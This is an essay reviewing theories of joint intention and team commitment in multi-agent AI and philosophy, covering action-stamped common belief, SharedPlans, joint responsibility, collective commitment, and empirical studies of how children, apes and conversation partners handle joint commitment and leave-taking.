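Friedenberg and Halpern give an imaginary case in which insisting on common belief could lead to deaths. After an earthquake, rescuers enter a collapsed building and secure parts of the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. Their work makes it even more dangerous to leave before the robot has finished. They expect the robot in two or three hours, but it takes eight. By then, the robot must consider that they may have given up on it. If the robot requires common belief, it will refuse to start, and everyone inside will have to wait a week for heavier machinery. If it requires only action-stamped common belief, it can begin, because that depends on what the rescuers believed while they were securing the roof.

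The example works better as an objection to requiring common belief than as evidence for the replacement. The robot has already learned that the rescuers have secured the roof. It could start on that information alone, whatever the rescuers believed while they worked.

### The condition behind the theorems

Friedenberg and Halpern go further and claim that action-stamped common belief is, "in a sense", necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour. They propose a condition that joint behaviour should meet, though they don't define the term. They motivate the condition with the example of two crooks, Jasper and Horace, who independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows how to disable only half of the security systems, and by luck they disable different halves. Both get away with the money, but this is not joint behaviour, because neither acted in the belief that the other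 would do his part.

Let χ be the statement that every member does their part whenever they are supposed to. The condition is that whenever a member acts for the group, that member believes χ. Theorem 7.1 says that if this condition holds throughout a model, then χ is action-stamped common belief. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Suppose Y acts. By the condition, Y believes χ.
2. The condition also holds in every course of events that Y considers possible. So in each of them, Z believes χ when he acts.
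3. Y therefore believes that Z will believe χ when he acts.
4. The same reasoning applies to what Z considers possible when he acts, and so on, which gives every further level.

Theorem 7.2 is the converse. If χ is action-stamped common belief throughout the model, then by the first level of that belief, anyone who acts believes χ, which is the condition.

As Friedenberg and Halpern point out, the proofs don't depend on what χ says, so anything that members always believe when they act is action-stamped common belief. The levels of belief are endless because the condition must hold everywhere in the model, including in courses of events that the agents merely consider possible. If Y thought that Z might attack without believing that she had set the traps, the condition would fail in one of those courses, so step 2 would fail too.

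The theorems show that a team needs action-stamped common belief if nobody in it ever acts without believing that everyone will do their part, but they don't show that every team needs it. The condition is demanding. Rescuers who enter the building thinking that the robot will probably come, but not quite believing it, would not meet it, although most people would say that they were working with the robot's operators. Friedenberg and Halpern accept that ordinary common belief is still necessary when the members have to act simultaneously.

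### What this leaves of the duty to inform

When Y hears at 11:30 that the enemy has captured Z, she is in the situation that joint intention theory was designed for, since she privately believes that the task has become impossible. If she and Z had been jointly committed, she would have had to try to make this mutually believed. In this case, that could have done harm. If her message had reached the soldier on the hill, he might have left before Z arrived. Her silence was harmless because she had already done her part. (Levesque and colleagues could reply that Y and Z had no joint persistent goal, since Z didn't know about the enemy, and that what they shared was a commitment to follow their training.)

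Suppose A decides that a convoy is hopeless and slips away, while B, who still has a part to do, follows a similar car, believing it to be A's. Action-stamped common belief concerns what agents believe while they act, so it no longer depends on A, who has stopped acting for the group. B still believes that both are doing their parts, and the definition doesn't require this to be true. Action-stamped common belief can therefore survive a miscoordinated termination, even though B goes on acting on a belief that has become false.

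One could repair this by making the duty to report part of what each member is supposed to do. Then whenever B acts, he believes that A is either still leading or going to tell him why not. Joint intention theory's weak goal gives B the same assurance, but the theory requires both drivers to mutually believe this throughout. Requiring the belief only when a member acts would be a useful relaxation for people who work at different times, such as successive shifts at a factory. It would change little for a convoy, where both drivers act all the time.

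Even then, how much the members need to know about each other depends on the task. B can stop wasting fuel once he hears that the convoy is over. If A wants to be sure that B has heard, A can repeat the message until B acknowledges it. B need not know whether his acknowledgement arrived, as long as he answers each repetition, so this takes only a few levels of knowledge. The robots carrying the glass need much more, because each can stop safely only if the other stops too. The theory's requirement of full mutual belief therefore suits the robots better than the convoy, which the theory was meant to explain.

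### Philosophers who reject the requirement

Several philosophers deny that people who act together need common knowledge of each other's intentions. Olle Blomberg argued in 2016 that they can even be wrong about each other's intentions. Friedenberg and Halpern find his argument convincing but compatible with their theorems, because their condition concerns only what the members believe the others will *do*. For example, I may be mistaken about why you are helping me, as long as the purpose I attribute to you would lead you to do what I need.

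Kirk Ludwig also argues that joint action doesn't require common belief. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that he has a much broader kind of cooperation in mind, in which people needn't be sure that the others will do their part. They agree that such cooperation doesn't require common belief, and limit their own claim to cases where people act only if they believe that everyone will do their part. This reply is fair, but it leaves much ordinary teamwork outside the scope of their theorems.

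*Lucky joint action* (Schönherr 2018) describes other ways of relaxing the requirement. Stephen Butterfill leaves common knowledge out of his definition, which allows for joint action by young children. Christopher Kutz requires only that participants be open to disclosing their attitudes. Cédric Paternotte argues that even a sentence spoken aloud in front of two people doesn't give them common knowledge, since neither can be certain that the other heard it correctly. He proposes a definition with a lower standard of justification.

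Schönherr argues that common knowledge would sometimes prevent a joint action. Suppose you and I travel together from Baltimore to Philadelphia. I want us to go on to New York, you want us to go on to Ocean City, and each of us wrongly thinks the other wants to go to the same place. Whoever knew the truth would fly to their own destination instead. We discover the mistake only when we reach Philadelphia, but Schönherr says we have still gone there jointly. In another of his cases, Sarah goes jogging with Bob only because she believes he would carry on if it rained. He wouldn't, but the weather stays fine and they finish their run.

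Friedenberg and Halpern don't discuss these cases, but their answer to Blomberg works here too. Both travellers correctly expect each other to go to Philadelphia, and Sarah and Bob correctly expect each other to finish the run. Joint intention theory has more difficulty with the trip, because the reason clause in a joint persistent goal should be the same for both members. Each traveller has a different reason and thinks the other shares it. If the theory is meant to cover everything people call acting together, this is a good counterexample. The theory fares better as a specification for dependable teams, since the travellers weren't one. A chance remark about Ocean City on the train could have ended their trip.

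## Commitment to a shared plan as well as a shared goal

Suppose a tree has fallen across a road between a river and a hillside, and A and B are jointly committed to clearing the road. The tree is too heavy for one winch, but two winches could drag it to either side. The branches hide A and B from each other, and A winches towards the river while B winches towards the hill. The tree doesn't move, although both have kept their commitment. Each wants the road clear and would tell the other on discovering that it was clear or that nobody could clear it.

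A joint persistent goal specifies the result but not the method. A joint intention to "winch the tree towards the river" would prevent the failure, but only because A and B would already have agreed on a method. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) point out that the first papers on joint intentions consider only actions whose steps are all specified.

### When a team needs to agree on a plan

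A team may have several plans that work and still fail because its members follow different ones, whereas a lone agent with a working plan can follow it without this risk. In *A Logical Theory of Coordination and Joint Ability*, Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance (2007) call a team jointly able to achieve a goal when its members know enough to achieve it if they choose to.

Their test for joint ability compares strategies, where a strategy lays down what a member will do in each situation:

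1. Each member starts with every strategy open to it.
2. A member drops a strategy if it has a better one. The better strategy must succeed wherever the other would, but not the reverse, given what the member believes about the strategies its teammates have kept.
3. The members repeat this until nobody has anything more to drop.
4. The team is jointly able if every combination of the remaining strategies achieves the goal.

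A cannot rule out either direction, because each works if B chooses the same one, and B is in the same position. Two of the four combinations of choices fail, so A and B are not jointly able to clear the road. If a wall blocked the hillside and both knew it, the river would be the only option, and they would not need to agree on anything.

An agent that sees what a teammate does may still not know how to act. In an example adapted from Ghaderi and colleagues, B must saw up the tree if no traffic is coming and wait if there is some. Only A can see the traffic. B can see A's torch and knows that A can see the road, but they have not agreed on a code. Lighting the torch could mean "traffic" or "clear", and either code would work if both used it, so B cannot tell what the light means. Now suppose that A must also light the torch when traffic is coming, to warn the drivers, and must otherwise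 keep it off. The task demands more of A, but the team can now do it, because A has only one right way to act and B can tell from the torch whether traffic is coming.

When team members have several ways to succeed and cannot tell which one their teammates will choose, they need a common plan. SharedPlans, joint responsibility and collective commitment are three accounts of what having a common plan requires.

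### SharedPlans and intending that

Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner's original SharedPlans theory, published in 1990, started from Martha Pollack's account of an individual plan. In that account, an agent with a plan believes that certain steps would amount to doing the action and that it can do each step. It also intends each step, and intends to do the whole action by doing them. Grosz and Sidner extended this to two agents by adding mutual belief. Neither agent had to intend the other's actions, and the theory needed no primitive joint intention. But Grosz and Kraus found that the theory did not commit an agent to its partner's success and hardly covered agents who had yet to work out a complete plan.

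Their revised theory distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. In their main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Kate intends to make the appetizer, which commits her to working out how and eventually to doing it. She cannot intend to make the lasagna, because agents can only intend to do their own actions, but she intends that Dan be able to make it. This keeps her from adopting any intention that she believes would conflict with his success and makes her consider helping him when she can, but it does not require her to plan his cooking.

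Suppose Kate and Dan have only one lasagna pan, and Kate thinks of making spinach squares, which also need it. If she intended only that dinner get made, she could take the pan and expect Dan to make spaghetti instead. But because she also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, she has to choose another appetizer.

A group has a *full* SharedPlan for an action when four conditions hold:

- The members mutually believe that each of them intends that the group do the action.
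- They mutually believe that a particular recipe, meaning a set of steps with constraints on them, is a way to do it.
- A member or subgroup has a complete plan for each step, unless the group has arranged for an outsider to do it.
- The others mutually believe that whoever is doing a step has a plan and can carry it out, and they intend that this person or subgroup be able to.

Dan must therefore believe that Kate has a recipe for the appetizer and that it will work, but he does not need to know what it is. Possibly nobody in the group knows the whole plan in detail.

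Grosz and Kraus expect most groups to have only a *partial* SharedPlan until they have done some of the work. The members may not have chosen all the steps or decided who will do them, but they must have a full plan for filling these gaps. Kate and Dan can begin planning dinner before they know what they will cook, as long as they have agreed on how to decide. A and B could likewise have a partial SharedPlan for the tree before choosing a direction, but it would commit them to choosing one together.

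The theory does not guarantee that members will notice every conflict. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna needs mushrooms, she may use them all in her appetizer without breaking any rule. The members could prevent this by telling each other every detail of their recipes, but Grosz and Kraus reject that because it would take far too much communication. They leave designers to decide how much each agent should disclose, depending on how serious an unnoticed conflict would be.

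### Joint responsibility

Jennings built a system called GRATE for industrial control, and in *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* he reports that its agents sometimes waited for the results of tasks that others had abandoned. He kept the joint persistent goal and added a commitment to the agreed way of achieving it. In *Towards a Cooperation Knowledge Level For Collaborative Problem Solving*, he calls the two commitments together joint responsibility.

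A member may drop its commitment to the goal on the grounds familiar from joint intention theory: the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. It may drop its commitment to the plan on four other grounds:

- A step has lost its point, for example because its intended result already holds.
- The team has followed the plan without achieving the goal.
- Somebody cannot carry out one of the steps.
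- Somebody has failed to carry out an agreed step.

A member may also drop the plan if it believes that a teammate has found one of these problems. In each case, it must try to tell all the others that it is no longer committed, and why.

Jennings illustrates the difference with three programs that diagnose faults in an electricity network. One monitors the network, another pinpoints the faulty equipment, and the third works out which area has lost power. If the monitoring program finds that the fault was only momentary, there is no longer a reason to pursue the goal. If the second program will never receive enough alarms to make a diagnosis, the goal is impossible. But if the network changes so much that the second and third programs are working from an outdated model, only the plan has failed, because the fault still needs diagnosing.

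Once the goal has lapsed, the team can stop. If only the plan has failed, the members are still committed to the goal and can look for another way to reach it. Jennings says that they may need to have the solution "abandoned or refined", and that they can reassess it only if they are told about the problem. Because the two kinds of failure call for different responses, a member must also give its reason for stopping. If the monitoring program reported only that it had stopped, the second program couldn't determine whether to stop as well or to request a new model.

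Joint responsibility also covers a failure that the original theory may not cover. Suppose B's winch breaks, but B thinks A could still clear the road with a saw. The duty to inform derived by Levesque and colleagues does not apply, because B does not believe that the goal is achieved or impossible. B could therefore go off to look for a saw while A waits at the other winch. Under joint responsibility, B must tell A at once that the plan has failed.

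### Collective commitment

Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge (2004), in *A Tuning Machine for Cooperative Problem Solving*, want a definition that a designer can adjust to each team, because they think no fixed definition can suit every team. Researchers who prove a theorem together may discuss their plan openly and check on each other's progress. Spies looking for the same man may each know only their own task, because one person planned the operation and told them nothing more.

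Their general scheme for a collective commitment to achieve φ by a plan P has three parts:

1. The members mutually intend φ. Each intends φ, each intends that all of them intend it, and so on without end.
2. Carrying out P would achieve φ.
3. For every step in P, some member has a commitment to another member to do it.

Each commitment in the third part is between two agents. One intends to do the step, the other wants it done, and the two mutually believe this. (Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge call these "social commitments", but they define them by mental states and not as public obligations.)

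The designer then chooses how much of this the whole group must mutually believe. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge name five settings:

| Commitment | Is the shared intention mutually believed? | Is it mutually believed that the plan would work? | What does the group mutually believe about who does what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robust** | Yes | Yes | Who has committed to each step |
| **Strong** | Yes | Yes | Only that someone has committed to each step |
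| **Weak** | Yes | No | Only that someone has committed to each step |
| **Team** | Yes | No | Nothing |
| **Distributed** | There need not be one | No | Nothing |

A team's commitment can be strong without being robust. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 each have a step to do. Agent 1 has promised its step to agent 2, agent 2 to agent 3, and agent 3 to agent 1. If only the two parties to each promise mutually believe that it exists, the commitment is not robust. It is still strong if all three agents mutually believe that someone has taken on every step.

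Robust commitment suits a small company whose members plan together, and lets all of them help revise who does what. Strong commitment is enough for a larger company where people make promises only within their sub-team. Weak commitment suits a company that leaves planning to a separate department. Team commitment suits one that keeps its employees' tasks confidential from each other, and distributed commitment suits outside contractors or the spies. Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge accept that the agents in the distributed case are not really a team.

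Because the collective commitment consists partly of commitments between pairs, a team whose plan goes wrong can often repair it by changing a few of those commitments instead of starting again. But unless the collective commitment is at least strong, the group need not have any mutual belief about whether its plan would work. With a weaker commitment, A and B could have a working plan for the tree without both knowing the plan, if someone else had told each of them which way to winch.

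### When one member finishes a step

The theories differ about what a member should do after finishing one step of a longer task. Suppose A and B have agreed that B will saw through the tree and A will then winch the pieces off the road. B finishes sawing, but A is waiting at the winch, out of sight of B, and cannot tell that the sawing is done.

In joint intention theory, the commitment to clearing the road does not require B to report that the sawing is done, because the road is not yet clear and B does not believe that it is. But A and B are also jointly committed to the sawing if A asked B to saw and B confirmed, as in the exchange that Smith and Cohen describe. When B finishes, B privately believes that a joint goal has been achieved, so by Theorem 4, B has a persistent goal of making this mutually believed. Tambe's STEAM uses a hierarchy of joint intentions to produce reports on individual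 steps in this way.

Grosz and Kraus do not make reporting part of their definition. They derive it from an axiom about helping, which applies when an agent intends that something be the case, does not believe that it is, and believes it can do something that would bring it about. The agent must then consider doing it. They apply the axiom to a member who fails at a step and tells the others so that someone can get it done. They don't work through the report of a successful step, but one can reconstruct it from the same axiom:

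1. B intends that the team clear the road.
2. B does not believe that the team will clear it as long as A is waiting.
3. B believes that if B tells A that the sawing is done, A will winch the pieces away and the road will be clear.
4. B must therefore consider telling A, and will form the intention to do so unless it conflicts with B's other intentions.

On this reconstruction, B must speak because A's step depends on the news. If B thinks that A heard the saw stop and will start winching, B already believes that the team will clear the road, and the axiom does not apply. Under joint intention theory, B could stay silent only if B believed that A and B already *mutually* believed that the sawing was done.

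The difference is greater at the last step. Suppose A is down the road holding back traffic when B drags the last piece clear. B now believes that the team has cleared the road, so the axiom gives B no reason to tell A, and B could drive home while A goes on stopping cars. B might have another reason to tell A, such as intending that A be willing to help again, but that reason would not come from the SharedPlan. If A and B have a joint persistent goal, however, B must make it mutually believed that the road is clear, even though no further step depends on it. This requirement protects members from wasting their time at the end of a task, whereas the SharedPlans derivation works best in the middle.

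It is less clear what Jennings's conditions require when B finishes sawing. One condition allows a member to drop the plan if a step has become pointless, and Jennings's examples include a step that the team has already carried out. Taken literally, this would apply every time a step succeeded, so B would have to announce that B was no longer committed to the plan just because the sawing was done. The condition makes more sense if it covers only steps that became unnecessary before anyone carried them out, for instance if the tree broke in two before B started sawing. On that reading, B has no duty to report ordinary progress. If A then fails to winch at the agreed time because nobody has said anything, an agreed step has not been carried out, and whoever notices must tell the others. A designer can avoid this delay by writing the message into the plan as a separate step. Jennings's electricity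 example includes such a message: the program that works out which area is without power passes its result to the program that needs it.

Dunin-Kęplicz and Verbrugge call their theory static: it describes what the members believe and intend at one moment, and it has no rule about who must report a finished step. But the strength of the commitment affects whom B would know to tell when a step is finished. With a robust commitment, B knows that A is to do the winching, and so would know to tell A. In a larger team with a strong commitment, B may know only that someone has taken it on, and could report to a leader instead. With a distributed commitment, B may not even know that there is a next step.

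### Goals that a team has to maintain

The theories discussed so far assume that a team wants to bring something about. Drivers in a convoy also want to stay within sight of each other, which they must keep doing for as long as the convoy lasts. A joint persistent goal fits this badly, because it requires the members to mutually believe that what they want is not yet true. Two drivers who set out within sight of each other already have what they want and only need to maintain it.

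One could restate the goal as "we have stayed within fifty metres of each other all the way home", which is false at the start and can become true on arrival. But if the gap reaches sixty metres even once, the goal becomes impossible, and the theory then requires the drivers to agree that they have failed when they should be closing the gap.

Kaminka, Yakir and colleagues, in *Towards Collaborative Task and Team Maintenance*, describe how Sanjeev Kumar and Philip Cohen extended joint intention theory to maintenance goals. Under Kumar and Cohen's definition, an agent maintaining p adopts the goal of making p true whenever it does not believe p. If the maintenance goal is persistent, the agent keeps it until it believes that maintaining p is impossible or irrelevant. Making p true once does not end the commitment. For example, a driver who has closed one gap must still close the next.

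Kaminka and colleagues object that agents should often act before p becomes false. For example, a robot leading a formation can keep sending out its position so that the followers adjust their speed before the gap grows too wide. In an earlier version of one of their systems, the followers tracked the leader by camera and the leader did nothing to help them keep their distance. In the new version, a designer can attach a condition such as "the followers can see the leader" to a joint task, and the leader and followers share responsibility for maintaining it throughout the task. The same method can maintain the team itself, for example by replacing a member who drops out. In tests with virtual agents and robots, the method improved performance in all their tasks compared with using achievement goals or leaving each agent to maintain the condition alone.

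Maintenance changes what the members have to tell each other. B's report that the sawing is done stays true, but a report that the gap is forty metres may be wrong a few seconds later. The members therefore need regular updates, or a rule that silence means all is well, which is only as reliable as their radio. They still have the original duty to tell each other when the maintenance should end, for instance because the leader learns that the road home is closed.

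## What partners owe each other when one wants to leave

Sally and Tim have agreed to walk to a village five miles away. After two miles, Tim decides he would rather be at home, though the path is clear, his feet are fine, and their reasons for going still hold. He turns round without telling Sally, who is a few steps ahead and still talking to him.

Levesque and colleagues' theory handles Tim's case badly because they designed it for members who discover something about the task, and he has discovered nothing about the walk.

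### No exit for a change of mind

Tim must have at least a weak goal towards the walk until he and Sally mutually believe that it is over. Since he has no news about the walk to report, he can have that goal only if he still wants to reach the village, and he doesn't. The UNTIL clause is therefore false, so he and Sally were never jointly committed, even during the first two miles.

By this definition, nobody can break a joint commitment by changing their mind, because anyone who changes their mind never had one. The definition is enough for a designer, who only needs to know that a program behaving like Tim fails the specification, but it doesn't help Sally, who thinks Tim owed her something and let her down.

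Partners can settle in advance when one of them may leave by choosing a suitable reason clause q. Suppose q is "we both still feel like walking". Under Smith and Cohen's version of the weak goal, Tim may give up the walk as soon as he stops feeling like it, as long as he wants Sally to know. This is a notice rule, under which either partner may leave at will but must say so. Sally can then rely on being told, but not on having company as far as the village. If q is instead "we have not agreed to call it off", Tim must keep walking until Sally lets him go, which is a permission rule. The logic can express both rules, but gives no reason to think that people who go for a walk together have adopted either.

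### Gilbert: a commitment that neither can undo alone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert defends the permission rule. In *Walking Together* (1990), she argued that people on a walk together are not free to leave without each other's agreement, and that each has the standing to rebuke the other for doing so. *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* (Blomberg, 2021) explains the account of joint commitment on which she bases this claim. If Sally and Tim each express readiness to be committed together to a walk, and it is common knowledge that they have done so, they create a single commitment that belongs to both of them. It requires them to act, as far as possible, as if they were parts of one body (or "person" or "unit") that intended the walk. Each then has an individual commitment to play a part, which lasts only as long as the joint one.

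If Tim had decided on his own to go for a walk, he could cancel the decision by changing his mind. He and Sally made the joint commitment together, so on Gilbert's view they can only cancel it together. When he turns back, he withholds something he owes Sally in particular. A passer-by may think him rude, but only Sally can demand that he come back or tell him he needn't. Gilbert holds that these obligations come from the joint commitment itself and are not moral obligations.

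Gilbert's account also separates what the pair intend from what each of them wants. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, discusses a case of hers in which two partners both privately lose their resolve before they reach the end. Suppose Sally has also had enough, and neither has told the other. Under joint intention theory, neither has a weak goal any longer, so there is no joint commitment. Gilbert thinks that they still jointly intend to reach the village until they tell each other they have changed their minds. Roelofs finds this intuitive but disagrees. He thinks it seems right mainly because their commitment to each other is still binding, which does not show that they still intend anything. He seems correct about the word "intend", but Gilbert still seems right that a commitment can outlast everybody's wish to keep it, which is the point that matters here.

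### Bratman: intentions that usually bring obligations

Michael Bratman, whose work on individual intention was Cohen and Levesque's starting point, builds shared intention out of the intentions of individuals. Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, quotes his conditions, which for the walk come to this:

1. Sally and Tim each intend that they walk to the village.
2. Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
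3. All this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if the partners can carry them all out. Sally's plan to take the river path does not mesh with Tim's plan to take the hill path, so they will have to agree on one path. Bratman considers the conditions sufficient for a shared intention but says there may be other ways to have one.

None of the conditions requires an obligation. When Tim loses his intention, the shared intention ends, whether or not Sally has noticed. In *Shared Intention and Mutual Obligation* (1999), Bratman explains why she still has a complaint, using a moral principle from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Roughly, if Tim deliberately leads Sally to count on him, knowing that she wants this assurance, he must do what he led her to expect unless she releases him. People who share an intention usually give each other such assurances, so they usually have obligations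 as well. As an exception, Bratman describes two people who sing a duet after telling each other that neither is obliged to go on.

Gilbert could answer that the singers have released each other from their obligations in advance, which they could do only if the obligations existed. This answer is hard to refute, but it leaves obligations that neither singer could ever hold the other to.

Both accounts imply that Tim should have spoken to Sally before turning back, and that she could have released him. They differ if Sally would rather have walked alone and agreed to go with Tim only out of kindness. She never wanted his assurance, so he owes her nothing under Scanlon's principle. On Gilbert's account, he still needed her agreement to turn back. Many people would feel that he should at least have said goodbye, which counts slightly in Gilbert's favour, although good manners would explain that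 feeling too.

### An agreement made under threat

Now suppose that Tim agreed to the walk only because Sally threatened to tell his employer about his debts. Halfway there, he slips away.

Bratman thinks a threat like this need not prevent a shared intention. Blomberg notes that Bratman keeps a separate, "moralized" notion of shared cooperative activity for cases without coercion. Tim may therefore share the intention to walk. But Scanlon's principle covers only assurances that people give voluntarily, so Tim owes Sally nothing for an assurance he gave under threat. If that is right, people can share an intention without being obliged to each other, and obligation cannot be part of what sharing an intention is.

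Gilbert accepts that people can enter a joint commitment under threat, and in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993) she argued that coerced agreements bind. In her view the obligation is not a moral one, so Sally's wrongdoing does not cancel it. Tim may be entirely justified in leaving, but he is still breaking an agreement. Some cases support her. For example, a commander who surrenders because he is surrounded and then fires on the soldiers who come to disarm him has broken his word, even though he gave it under threat.

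One can explain the surrender on moral grounds, however, because everyone in a war is safer if surrenders can be trusted. No similar reason applies to Sally's blackmail. If she rebuked Tim for leaving, he could reply that she had forced him to come, and it is hard to see what standing she would have left to complain. Gilbert can insist that an obligation remains, but it no longer explains why a deserted partner may complain, which was her reason for introducing it, so Bratman has the stronger argument in this case.

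Force raises a different problem from threats. If Sally seized Tim by the arm and dragged him to the village, they would not be cooperating, even if they had agreed to go together. Blomberg calls this brute coercion because it bypasses the other person's intentions. Bratman's second condition rules it out by requiring Sally to intend that they get there by way of Tim's intention as well as her own. Blomberg argues that Gilbert's account does not rule it out if partners merely act as if they were parts of a single *agent*, because they could then rationally force each other towards that agent's goal. He thinks the account can rule out force if partners instead aim to do what a single, properly functioning *body* would do.

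Gilbert gave Blomberg an example in which force seems compatible with acting together, though not with full cooperation. Two people are cooking when the oven door breaks, and one shoves the other against it to keep the heat in. The second cook protests but may be glad afterwards, whereas a partner who wants to leave is unlikely to be glad of being forced to stay. So even if Gilbert is right that Sally may demand that Tim come back, it does not follow that she may force him to.

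### Whether children take leave

Experiments can show whether people behave as if leaving required something of them, but they cannot settle what Tim owes Sally. Someone may say goodbye out of habit or politeness, so isolating the effect of a commitment requires comparing partners who made an agreement with partners who did the same thing without one.

*Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments on whether an agreement to play together changes how children behave when one partner leaves. In the first, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or joined the child's game uninvited, and later stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds more often waited for her or tried to bring her back if she had made an agreement with them. The agreement made no difference among the 24 two-year-olds. In the second, the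 researchers enticed 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away from an activity with an adult. Children who had agreed to play together more often acknowledged that they were leaving, for example by looking at the adult or handing her the toy.

General politeness does not easily explain this, because a polite child should acknowledge leaving an adult whether or not they had an agreement. But the agreement may have made the adult seem friendlier or more interested, and children might pay more attention to such a partner without feeling obligated to her. The acknowledgements fit a rule that requires notice better than they fit Gilbert's rule, because a child who hands over the toy shows that she is leaving but does not ask permission.

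Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments*, found that a joint commitment affects more than how children leave. Three-year-olds either agreed to assemble a puzzle with a puppet or assembled their own puzzle alongside it. Children who had agreed to work together were more likely to stop and wait for the puppet, to help it without being asked, and to take over its role when necessary. They were not clearly more likely to tell on the puppet if it cheated, or to share the rewards equally.

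These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that all joint action meets Bratman's conditions. Butterfill considers it unlikely that two- and three-year-olds can form intentions about other people's intentions, as the second condition requires. Together, these points suggest that children can treat an agreement as special before they can share an intention in Bratman's sense. They do not refute Bratman, since he offers only sufficient conditions.

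### Bonobos and chimpanzees

Apes cannot make a spoken agreement, so researchers have studied what they do when something interrupts them. Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2020), in *Bonobos engage in joint commitment*, interrupted grooming among 15 bonobos at a French zoo. In 39 trials, a keeper called one partner away by name and gave it food. In another 49, the keeper noisily opened and closed a door, which usually meant food was coming for the whole group, so both partners had a reason to stop.

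The pairs resumed grooming after 80% of the calls and 83% of the door noises, averaged across pairs. As a control, the researchers recorded 26 interruptions of bonobos playing alone or grooming themselves, and these resumed only 50% and 66% of the time. The pairs took 87 seconds on average to start again, nearly always in the same place, and hardly ever groomed or played with anyone else before then. They returned to the same part of the body in only 40% of cases. The groomer was more likely to restart the grooming than the partner being groomed, so bonobos don't seem to have come back just because being groomed is pleasant.

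The results on leave-taking were less clear. Bonobos that were called away alone signalled less before going than those that left because of a noise that affected everybody. The opposite would be expected if bonobos recognise that walking out on a partner needs some acknowledgement. Heesen and colleagues suggest that the prospect of a group meal excited the animals and made them communicate more. On returning, however, bonobos signalled more if they had been called away. They also signalled more when leaving a higher-ranking partner or one they had a weak bond with. People are similarly more polite to superiors and strangers, so this pattern suggests something like politeness, or wariness, at least as much as commitment.

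Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues (2021) studied unstaged interruptions in *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, filming 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees at four zoos. After 1,052 interruptions with an outside cause, such as a noise or another ape intruding, the original partners resumed their activity 71% of the time on average. Neither rank nor the strength of their bond made a difference. But an interruption could be as short as three seconds, and the partners usually stayed where they were, so many of these resumptions may show only that an ape looked up and then carried on. When the interruption was food, the partners resumed only 28% of the time.

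*Assessing joint commitment as a process*, as its title begins, asks instead how apes get into and out of an activity. In this study, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, analysed 1,242 episodes of grooming and play. They separate commitment as a feeling of obligation from the exchange of signals by which partners establish and dissolve it, and they studied only the signals:

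| | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| **Looked at each other or signalled before starting** | 90% | 69% |
| **Looked or signalled before parting** | 92% | 86% |
| **Average length of the parting phase** | 16.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| **Partings with a mutual exchange** | 51% | 39% |

The high figures for parting include cases where only one partner gave a look. Only about half of the bonobos' partings, and fewer of the chimpanzees', involved a mutual exchange. These exchanges were more common after play (60%) than after grooming (35%), perhaps because rough play can turn into a fight if one side misjudges when it is over. Bonobos also spent less time taking leave of close partners. Heesen and colleagues compare this to human politeness, but think it more likely that the apes were simply more alert around those they knew less well.

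None of these studies compares apes that have a commitment with apes doing the same thing without one. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (2022) raises the more basic objection that an ape that returns to a partner may just want more of a rewarding activity. Researchers typically infer a commitment when a partner sacrifices something to keep the activity going, and bonobos do poorly by this standard. Heesen and colleagues report that bonobos kept grooming through the interruption in only 3% of trials in the 2020 experiment, while three-year-old children in earlier research turned down a personal reward and kept their commitment in about 70 to 80%. The comparison is rough, since zoo bonobos are used to coming when a keeper calls. Still, a persistent goal is meant to rule out leaving whenever something better turns up.

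*Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025) describes bonobos and chimpanzees trying to get a human partner to resume a tug-of-war. It concludes that such attempts are necessary for joint commitment but not sufficient, because the apes may enjoy the game and understand that it needs two players. The same caution applies to very young children, because researchers also have to judge them largely by their gestures.

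### Conversations that end at the wrong time

In a review of research on human conversation, Heesen and colleagues note that people who openly suggest stopping often blame something outside the conversation, as in "I really have to go". Strangers give more of these excuses than friends do. In the terms of joint intention theory, people tend to disguise a change of mind as a discovery that they can't continue. This suggests they think not wanting to continue is a poor reason to leave, or at least an impolite one to give.

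In *Do conversations end when people want them to?*, a post on his blog Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni describes how he and his colleagues studied this question in 2021. They first asked 806 people online about their most recent conversation. Only 17% said it ended when they first felt ready, 48% said it went on too long, and 34% said they had never felt ready for it to end.

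They then brought 366 people into a laboratory in pairs and told them to talk for as long as they liked, between one and 45 minutes. Everyone had to stay for the full hour, so nobody could go home early by finishing quickly. The researchers had to stop 57 of the 183 pairs at the 45-minute limit. Among the 126 pairs who ended their own conversations, 16% of people said they stopped when they wanted to, 52% had wanted to stop sooner, and 31% had wanted to go on. Only 30% of the conversations ended when at least one partner wanted them to.

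The Harvard Gazette (2021) reported that about 2% of conversations ended when both partners wanted them to, and gave the total as 932. That total combines 806 online reports with 126 laboratory conversations. The researchers heard from both partners only in the laboratory, so the 2% represents two or three of those 126 conversations.

The pairs did not do better because partners' preferred stopping times differed by ten minutes on average, and people who guessed when their partner wanted to stop were off by nine. In almost half the pairs, both partners wanted to stop sooner or both wanted to go on. When both wanted to stop sooner, each carried on after privately losing the will to, like Gilbert's two walkers.

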